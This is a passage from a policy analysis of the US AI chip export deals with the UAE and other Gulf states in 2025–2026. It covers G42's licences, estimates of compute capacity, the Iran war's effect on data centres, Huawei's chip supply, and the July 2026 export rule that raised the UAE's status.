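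The November 2025 licence was much smaller, at 35,000 GB300s. These are stronger than GB200s, but even at McGuire's estimate that Nvidia's best chip that autumn equalled about four H100s, the licence comes to about 140,000 H100-equivalents, less than half the Biden ceiling. Just Security estimates that 35,000 chips would fill a 100-megawatt data centre, 2 percent of the 5,000 megawatts planned for Abu Dhabi. The Middle East Institute, which supports the deals, uses a rule of thumb of 500,000 chips per gigawatt, which would put the licensed chips at 70 megawatts.

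These amounts are small compared with the world's supply. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) gives estimates from the research group Epoch AI that imply about 44 million H100-equivalents were in use worldwide in July 2026. G42's licence covered about 0.2 or 0.3 percent of that, far too little to slow American construction noticeably. A full year's quota for the whole UAE would be nearly 3 percent, which American buyers might notice. McGuire's warning therefore depends on how much G42 buys now that the Commerce Department has removed the cap.

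### What defenders of the deals reply

David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that American cloud companies would own and operate "the vast majority of the compute" in the UAE. This is consistent with the reported split, which gives American operators four-fifths of the chips. If that split holds, it largely answers McGuire's objection to Emirati operators, though not the objection from Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy. But the split came from a preliminary agreement, and the July 2026 rule sets no limit on G42's purchases, so the rule doesn't ensure that American companies keep the majority.

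Sacks also pointed to a promise that the UAE would pay for AI infrastructure in the United States "at least as large and powerful as that in UAE", according to CEPA. Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, said the company would mirror in the United States whatever it built at home, according to The Standard's *Washington bets on UAE as its advanced AI outpost*. Taken literally, these promises mean that at least half of the capacity the UAE pays for would be in the United States.

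It is hard to tell how much of the promised money is real. Semafor reported that when Washington approved the first chip exports to American companies in the UAE in October 2025, the Emirati side had agreed to reciprocal investments of an unspecified amount. ChinaTalk doubted the UAE's larger pledge of $1.4 trillion over ten years, because the country's existing direct investment in the United States was only $38 billion. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warn that such totals often include projects already under way.

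The UAE's promise to fund data centres in the United States does far more to address the worry about where computing power is located than the worry about scarce chips. Even if the UAE pays in full, the money helps only where funding is the constraint. If chips are the bottleneck, an Emirati-funded data centre in Texas has to get them from the same limited supply as everyone else.

Defenders have a stronger argument about electricity. Patel and colleagues argue that the Gulf can provide power and cheap capital just as American grids reach their limits, so the deals will increase the computing power available to American AI companies. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* also says that grid bottlenecks and slow permits are pushing companies to build abroad, although it raises concerns about the dependence that follows. If an American developer has chips but no power to run them at home, a site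 in Abu Dhabi adds to its capacity without reducing computing power in the United States.

But the Gulf's advantage was modest even before the war. Just Security cites a model in which connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the UAE and 24 in the United States. The UAE's power supply is also limited. The full campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

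### Whether the largest data centres are in the UAE

McGuire gave no date for his forecast, and five months is too short a time to refute it. But no data centre in the UAE was close to being the world's largest in late 2026. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were still due that year, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*, published on 26 October. When the July rule came out, G42 had received only a first batch of chips, of unknown size.

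At 350,000 to 500,000 chips per gigawatt, those 200 megawatts would power 70,000 to 100,000 chips. If the chips were GB200s, they would amount to about 175,000 to 250,000 H100-equivalents. The 60-odd sites in Epoch AI's July data average just under 200,000 H100-equivalents, so the first phase would be about average in size on a list that American sites dominate.

When Trump announced the full campus in May 2025, Lennart Heim, an analyst at the think tank RAND, calculated that it could support 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, more than any other major project announced by then. Those chips would have roughly the computing power of 6 million H100s. American plans have grown since. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that one site will have the equivalent of 5.1 million H100s by the end of 2028, with Oracle owning the chips and OpenAI using them. Stargate UAE's planned gigawatt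 would have about a quarter of the New Mexico site's computing power with GB200s, or somewhat more with newer chips.

The UAE may not build a single giant campus. Six people told Reuters that Emirati officials were revising the plan because of the war with Iran, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Four of the six said the campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

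### What the Iran war changed

The war began in February 2026, when the United States and Israel struck Iran and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video that showed its location on a map. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has been attacked.

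Emirati officials are now considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls, and might put the most sensitive facilities inside mountains. Industry sources expect the first phase to continue with some added protection.

Just Security's modelling suggests that a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States. It assumed a six-month delay, a 10 percent rise in construction costs, excluding computing equipment, and annual war insurance at 0.5 percent of capital spending, and it calls these assumptions relatively conservative. At that rate, insurance for Stargate UAE, which is expected to cost $30 billion, would be about $150 million a year.

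Gulf state-backed companies kept working on the Abu Dhabi campus, and Humain still plans more than 6 gigawatts in Saudi Arabia, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). Humain's licence covers only a small part of that capacity, and the company was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors.

The war makes the large buildout McGuire forecasts less likely, but it could make the Emirati ownership he objects to more common. American hyperscalers have to justify building in Abu Dhabi rather than at home, where a site now looks safer and more profitable. G42 is building up its own country's industry with cheap state-backed capital, so it has more reason to accept a poor return. If American companies hold back and G42 doesn't, the UAE will end up with fewer data centres than it planned, and Emiratis will run a larger share of them.

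## Whether the deals weaken American export controls

The Commerce Department licensed chip exports to G42 case by case for about eight months. It approved the first 35,000 chips in November 2025, then waived the company's licence requirement in July 2026 until at least April 2027. Most other companies in the UAE still need licences, and no other Gulf state appears to have received the same treatment. The damage to the wider export control system is therefore smaller so far than some critics imply.

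Licensing lets the US government refuse a sale or attach conditions to it, which gives Washington bargaining power over buyers who badly want the chips. The system also depends on consistency, because other governments are more willing to accept American rules if they think Washington applies them evenly.

McGuire's quoted statements don't include a general argument that the Gulf deals weaken export controls. He contributes mainly on bargaining power, by arguing in detail that nobody else can supply the chips. He came close to the consistency argument in his ChinaTalk interview, but he was talking about sales to China. He said that a fixed limit had been simple to hold, and that once Washington began allowing chips slightly better than China's best, companies had a "perverse" incentive to exaggerate how good Chinese chips were. Other critics argue that the UAE deal gave up the power to refuse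 and set a bad precedent.

### The argument that the Gulf would buy from Huawei

The main argument for the deals is that refusing Gulf states would push them towards Huawei. David Sacks wrote in May 2025, after meeting Sheikh Tahnoon, that American companies were "no longer the only game in town" and that the country that built its "partner ecosystem" fastest would win (Fortune, 2025). He said in Riyadh that month that Biden's controls were "never intended to capture friends, allies, strategic partners" (KSL, *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*). Microsoft and Nvidia had also warned that Biden's rules would send allies to China (The National).

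This depends on Huawei having chips to sell. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 report for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire argues that it has very few. He wrote the report to oppose selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China, and he mentions the Gulf only in passing.

McGuire compared how much computing power Nvidia and Huawei produce each year, taking chip performance from the product roadmaps that both companies published in 2025. Huawei's production is less certain. The Commerce Department put China's 2025 output at 200,000 AI chips, while people familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire used 400,000 as his median case and doubled it for a deliberately aggressive case. He assumed that Nvidia's production would grow 50 percent a year from 4.5 million chips in 2025.

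| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia's output, in chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's output, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei's output, aggressive case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, median case | under 3% | about 2% | 1% |
| Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's, aggressive case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

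(McGuire doesn't give the median share for 2026. It is half the aggressive share because the median case assumes half as many of the same chips.)

The best American chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's best in late 2025, and McGuire expected it to be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. A few months earlier, he had given ChinaTalk a figure of 26 times. The estimate depends on which chips and dates are compared, but even 17 times is a very large gap.

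Some of his simplifications favour Huawei. He used advertised performance, although researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that Huawei's best chip performed only 60 percent as well as an H100. He also left out Google, whose chips would add about a third to Nvidia's total. His estimates are more open to error on supply. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC illicitly made nearly 3 million processor dies (the pieces of silicon inside the chips) for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, and another leak of that size would make his forecast wrong. McGuire also helped design the export controls he was evaluating.

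The evidence from 2026 mostly supports him, but it is thin and doesn't include a count of the chips Huawei actually made that year. Bloomberg had reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2026, well under his median case. Even 2 million Huawei chips, each weaker than an H100, would have added less than 5 percent to the roughly 44 million H100-equivalents in use worldwide that July, an estimate based on Epoch AI's data. Moonshot's reliance on rented overseas chips also suggests that Chinese chips were not plentiful at home.

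### How much bargaining power Washington had

If a buyer has no comparable alternative, the seller can hold it to strict terms, because walking away would cost the buyer more than accepting them. McGuire wrote that the 35,000 GB300s meant for the UAE equalled half of Huawei's Chinese production in 2025, even in the aggressive case. His own ratio of five to one gives a lower figure:

35,000 × 5 = 175,000 Huawei chips

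That is 22 percent of the aggressive case and 44 percent of the median one. He may have counted each GB300 as two chips, since Nvidia puts two graphics processors in a GB300 unit. Either way, Huawei would have had to give one Emirati company a large part of a year's production. The UAE's reported quota of 500,000 chips a year would have been out of reach:

500,000 × 5 = 2,500,000 Huawei chips

This is more than Huawei's 2026 output in the aggressive case, so Huawei couldn't have equipped the campus that the UAE announced. It could probably have equipped a modest data centre in the Gulf if Beijing was willing to leave Chinese developers short of chips. McGuire also found no evidence that a Chinese company owned and ran a large AI data centre outside China.

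Washington had already used this bargaining power with some success. G42 distanced itself from Chinese companies to get more American chips, as Alhurra notes. In 2025, the Commerce Department reportedly approved sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges, according to Just Security.

Supporters of the deals can reply that Chinese supply may grow. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Trump's Seismic, Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift*, a May 2025 analysis that otherwise raises concerns about the deals, says that chip controls didn't stop Huawei's progress and may have encouraged it. Early choices also tend to last, because engineers write software for one company's chips and operators design their buildings around them. A country that started with Huawei might stay with Huawei even if better chips became available.

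This is a good reason to sell early rather than shut the Gulf out for years, but it doesn't follow that Washington should sell without conditions. Being tied to Nvidia would also make it expensive for G42 to switch suppliers, which should strengthen Washington's position when G42 places its next order. G42 accepted security and reporting requirements in November 2025, so there was little sign that conditions were driving it to Huawei.

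McGuire describes a way Huawei could become a real competitor abroad. He estimates that if Nvidia sold 3 million H200s to China in 2026, China would acquire more computing power that year than it could produce domestically in any year before 2028 or 2029. Chinese companies could then build subsidised data centres overseas, using American chips or Chinese ones they no longer needed at home. By his reasoning, H200 sales to China would reduce American bargaining power in the Gulf.

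### What the July 2026 rule changed

BIS sorts countries into groups that determine how easily they can receive sensitive goods. The UAE was in groups D:3 and D:4, which carry restrictions related to chemical and biological weapons and to missiles, until the July 2026 UAE rule moved it to group A:5, alongside close allies such as the United Kingdom and Australia.

Buyers in A:5 countries can normally use Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), an exemption that replaces individual licences with certifications and record-keeping. Eligible goods include some military items, commercial satellites and equipment for civil nuclear power. For the UAE, BIS limited the exemption to approved organisations.

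The change of group would also have ended chip licensing for the whole country, because BIS was enforcing its worldwide chip licence requirement only in certain restricted groups, including D:4. BIS therefore wrote a special provision to keep the requirement for the UAE. Exporters still need a licence for advanced AI chips unless the final recipient and all end users are Emirati government agencies or companies approved in a new list, Supplement No. 8. The Federal Register text treats buyers as follows:

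| Buyer in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | STA for other sensitive goods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Yes, until 6 April 2027 | No |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | Yes | Yes |
| MGX, a state-backed investment company | No, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | No |
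| All other companies, including state-owned ones | No | No |

Other companies can ask to join the list. The commerce secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The rule doesn't require the commerce secretary to consult the Defense Department.

Several accounts overstate what changed. Il Foglio's headline says Trump lifted a "ban", but the Commerce Department had already licensed 35,000 chips for G42. Just Security describes the access of the Emirati government and G42 as "near-unfettered", which is fair for quantity but omits the restrictions on end users and the expiry date on G42's approval. In an August letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren claims that G42 can get AI chips "and other sensitive U.S. technology" without a licence, but the list approves G42 only for chips.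 The law firm Latham & Watkins warns exporters not to assume that the government's approval extends to state-linked companies.

McGuire's quoted posts are about the rule's consequences and don't misstate its terms. But his forecast that the world's largest data centres will be in the UAE assumes that G42, or American companies, can keep buying large numbers of chips for years. For G42, that depends on what happens in April 2027.

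### Whether case-by-case licensing gave way

After the July change, there will "no longer be room for debate within the administration" about G42's purchases, a former Commerce Department official said in a Reuters story carried by ThePrint. This matters because internal objections held up G42's chips for months in 2025. Warren's letter cites a Politico report that career staff advised against the change and that the administration overruled them. BIS expects the change to reduce licence applications by only about 50 a year, but a single application can cover tens of thousands of chips.

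Washington has kept one strong bargaining position, because G42 and Core42 will have to apply to stay on the list if they haven't become American companies by 6 April 2027. Officials could then demand, for example, the shared monitoring system that G42 said it intended to build. But they may not, since BIS can also extend the approval by issuing a notice. Morgan Lewis points out that the rule doesn't define what becoming an American company means. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42, and Just Security accepts that this would give Washington more oversight.

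Just Security found no new security commitments from the UAE in July and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. BIS said the UAE had committed to matching investments in American AI infrastructure, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war*, but Sacks had described much the same promise in 2025.

Talal Al Kaissi, chief executive of the G42 company Core42, argues that raising the UAE's export status will strengthen AI security, and he has called some of the commentary inaccurate (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). G42's compliance system may well be good, but Morgan Lewis notes that Emirati companies developed such systems to meet the requirements of earlier authorisations, which is evidence that licensing worked.

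### The government's reasons and the charge of payment

BIS gave mainly diplomatic and commercial reasons for the change. In the Federal Register, it cited the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner since September 2024, its "key role" in the American campaign against Iran, and its position as the largest US trading partner in the Middle East. It also credited the UAE with over $1 trillion of direct investment in the United States. This figure is hard to reconcile with the $38 billion that ChinaTalk reported in 2025, unless BIS was counting pledges or other kinds of holdings.

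The UAE carried out dozens of air strikes on Iran and intercepted hundreds of missiles during the war, according to the Chinese news site Guancha's (2026) summary of a Wall Street Journal report. But Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Journal that by helping in the war, the UAE hadn't necessarily shown it could "keep a data center secure".

McGuire reportedly called the decision "impossible to justify on national security or economic grounds" and said the only explanation was that "the UAE paid for it". Both quotations appear in *US lawmakers question Trump's UAE AI chip policy change* (2026), an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, which credits them to the Wall Street Journal.

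The quotation probably came from the Financial Times. Warren's letter attributes the same words to unnamed "experts" and cites a Financial Times story of 10 July and a Politico story from later that month, but RT printed the quotation before Politico's story came out. The accusation of payment is less well supported, because the letter doesn't repeat it and RT has an interest in stories about American corruption. Both plausibly came from one statement to the Financial Times.

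The financial ties are well documented. Sheikh Tahnoon paid $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that Trump, the envoy Steve Witkoff and their sons founded. Guancha dates the deal to four days before Trump's second inauguration. MGX, which Tahnoon chairs, later used World Liberty's stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to hold a steady value, to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Trump made $263 million in connection with the sale of the stake, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026).

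The White House has denied any conflict of interest. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that the discussions hadn't involved the Trump family or World Liberty's executives. But he declined to comment when a congressman asked whether he had discussed the UAE's chip controls with Witkoff.

McGuire's "only one explanation" is too strong. Tahnoon made the investment in January 2025, yet the Commerce Department reportedly had no plans to approve chips for G42 later that year. The licence-free access came 18 months after the investment and less than five months after the war began, so the war explains the timing better. The money may also have helped, but no public evidence settles the question. The suspicion alone can do some harm to export controls, because a government that thinks access is for sale has less reason to spend money on security.

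### Whether other countries will get the same terms

According to Warren's letter, the UAE is the only country in A:5, its new group, that belongs to none of the four international arrangements through which governments coordinate export controls. Emirati officials had pointed to India, which won better trade terms after becoming a major defence partner in 2016. But India is also in A:5, so by Warren's account it had joined at least one of those arrangements, and the UAE was asking for more than India got.

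No other Middle Eastern state, including Israel and Saudi Arabia, had this status in July 2026, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026). Just Security expected both countries to seek it. Morgan Lewis told clients to treat the UAE rule as the template for other Gulf or strategic partners. It also reported that Kessler had told Congress the administration no longer planned a general replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule. Without a general rule, each government has to negotiate its own terms and can use the UAE's as its opening demand.

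No public report shows that another country has received the same terms since. In November 2026, Israel, the UAE and Qatar signed an American-led declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026). It proposes working groups on subjects such as supply chains and security, which is far less than access to chips without a licence. Saudi Arabia has reason to ask for more, because Humain had advertised plans for 600,000 chips over three years and its November 2025 licence covers 35,000.
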